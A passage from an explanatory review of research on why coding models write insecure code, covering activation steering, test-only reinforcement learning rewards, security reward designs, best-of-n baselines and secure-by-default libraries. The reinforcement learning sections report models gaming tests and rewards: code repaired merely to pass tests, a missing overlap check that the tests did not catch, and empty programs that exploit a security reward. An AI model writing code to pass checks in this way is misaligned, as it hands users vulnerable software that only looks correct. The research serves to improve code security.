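When the model later writes new code, CrypSteer adds this direction to its activations *h* at the same layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *ασv*.

Here *σ* measures how widely activations vary between programs, and *α* sets the strength of the push. The table shows results for *α* = 1. A "valid" program passed checks of its structure and library calls, though nobody ran it.

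| Model | Secure, unsteered | Secure, steered | Gain in secure programs (points) | Gain in programs both secure and valid (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 77.1% | 15.00 | 9.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 67.0% | 10.80 | 5.70 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 10.42 | 5.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% | 68.7% | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2% | 69.5% | 5.28 | 2.32 |

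Pushing the other way made the code less secure, and Llama's rate fell from 62.1% to 33.2%. The researchers also recalculated the direction without the type of misuse they were about to test. Security still improved by 3.9 to 13.2 points, so the method does more than copy a particular repair. These models already represent a general difference between safer and less safe cryptographic choices, and a small push makes them choose the safer one more often. This supports the view that some omissions involve knowledge the models have but don't use. It doesn't show whether training data or training rewards led the models to prefer the insecure choice.

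Steering has limits as a remedy. In four of the five models, doubling the steering strength lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. The researchers tested only fairly small models, and CrypSteer's "secure" examples of encryption modes used CBC, which can't detect tampering.

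### Training that rewards passing tests

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write programs that score well. If the score depends only on functional tests, all four versions of the encryption program earn the same reward, so training does not favor the secure one. Wu and colleagues suggest that this focus on passing tests may explain why agents include the checks that any careful programmer would write but rarely account for how someone might attack the program.

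A direct test would train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in a security term, then attack the code each copy writes. The closest evidence of harm comes from agents that see tests while they work. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), agents wrote programs that follow network protocols. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's HTTP programs succeeded 25% of the time when it had no tests, and 42% when it could repair its code until the tests passed. The researchers explain that a repair made to pass a test can introduce a new weakness. The rate was 25% again in a third set-up, so test feedback doesn't always do harm.

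In the same study, Kimi-2.6 wrote programs that reassemble messages from fragments. The instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, but the tests only checked that normal messages were reassembled correctly. Three of the programs passed every test but had no overlap check, and 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The model was able to write the check, because it included one in another set-up, where only two of 27 attacks succeeded.

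Researchers have begun to put security into the reward itself. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combine two scores:

*R* = *αR*_func + *βR*_sec.

The first score rewards programs that run and produce output, and the second penalises security problems that Bandit finds. Bandit found none in the small trial, so every program got the same security score. The model couldn't learn anything from that score, so the trial barely tested the idea.

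A model can also exploit a security reward by writing an empty program, which has no vulnerabilities. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses an AI model to judge whether code is vulnerable, and gives extra reward to programs close in length and structure to what the code-writing model produced before this training. This discourages empty answers, but it may also discourage repairs that need a different design. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a second model to pick out the tokens that implement a protection, and rewards those tokens. A missing protection has no tokens to mark, so the method also penalises the whole program according to the number and severity of its vulnerabilities. In both methods, the trained model can learn only about faults that its AI judge detects.

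### Comparing methods at equal cost

Many of these methods call the model several times for one answer, and several plain attempts might have worked just as well. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, checked this by giving the methods and a simple alternative, best-of-*n*, the same number of calls. Best-of-*n* generates several programs and keeps the one that a ranking program ranks highest, based largely on a static analyser's findings.

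Kadam compared 66 published techniques for improving security, readability or speed on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one did better on their own target than a single attempt. Only one clearly beat best-of-*n*, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did clearly worse. The security techniques reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure. In a separate comparison of training methods, fine-tuning beat best-of-*n* only on the warnings counted by its own analyser.

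Retrieval didn't generally beat best-of-*n* on CWEval or BaxBench either. This doesn't overturn the Java result, which came from using material chosen for cryptographic libraries, but the Java study didn't compare retrieval with best-of-*n*. Best-of-*n* helps only if the ranking program can detect the fault.

### Libraries that require the safe choice

The language a model writes in can matter more than which model it is. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs checked a login token's signature without fixing which algorithm to accept. In Python it was 4%, with the same 32 models. The Python library refuses to read a token unless the caller lists the permitted algorithms:

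```
decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

A program that leaves out the list stops with an error, so ordinary functional tests fail until someone adds the list. The library thus turns a security omission into a functional fault, which models and users are good at finding.

Whether Python or JavaScript programs are more secure depends on the task. For reading YAML data, 80% of working Python programs were insecure, and no working JavaScript programs were. The Python exercise imported an unsafe loader, which most programs used, while the JavaScript library is safe by default. JavaScript did worse when the task was to evaluate a mathematical expression. Python can parse one safely with its standard library, but JavaScript has no built-in parser, so the models' programs mostly ran the user's text as code.

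These comparisons support the idea that models take the easiest option available, though the evidence for several weakness types comes from only one or two exercises. The comparisons also can't fully separate the effect of the library from that of the training data. If a library rejects tokens without a stated algorithm, nearly all public code that uses it will state one, and models will learn from that code.

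Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* by randomly assigning one of five libraries to each of 256 Python developers, who then completed short encryption tasks. PyCrypto, the most popular library, left the developer to choose the cipher, mode and starting value, and used ECB mode by default. Three others, designed to be easier to use, handled most of these settings automatically.

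The researchers compared the odds that a working solution was secure, meaning the number of secure solutions for each insecure one. In tasks with a shared key, the odds were about 11 times as high with PyNaCl as with PyCrypto, 19 times with cryptography.io and 25 times with Keyczar. But Keyczar's documentation was so poor that its users produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. cryptography.io lost most of its advantage in public-key tasks, where developers had to use its more complicated lower-level functions.

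Documentation and examples also affected the choices. Eleven PyCrypto users picked DES, an outdated cipher, and nine of them named blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. No library made certificate checking easy. Only 22% of the solutions to that task worked, and none was secure. Across all tasks, about 20% of working solutions were insecure although the people who wrote them believed they were secure.

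Real projects show the same pattern. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (Wickert and Breitfelder, 2021) found at least one misuse in 52% of Python projects, and credits the design of some Python libraries with preventing mistakes that were much more common in studies of Java and C. Better libraries still leave many mistakes possible. Acar and colleagues counted CBC and CTR as secure modes even without authentication. PyNaCl users didn't have to choose a cipher, but they had to supply the nonce and could still repeat it.
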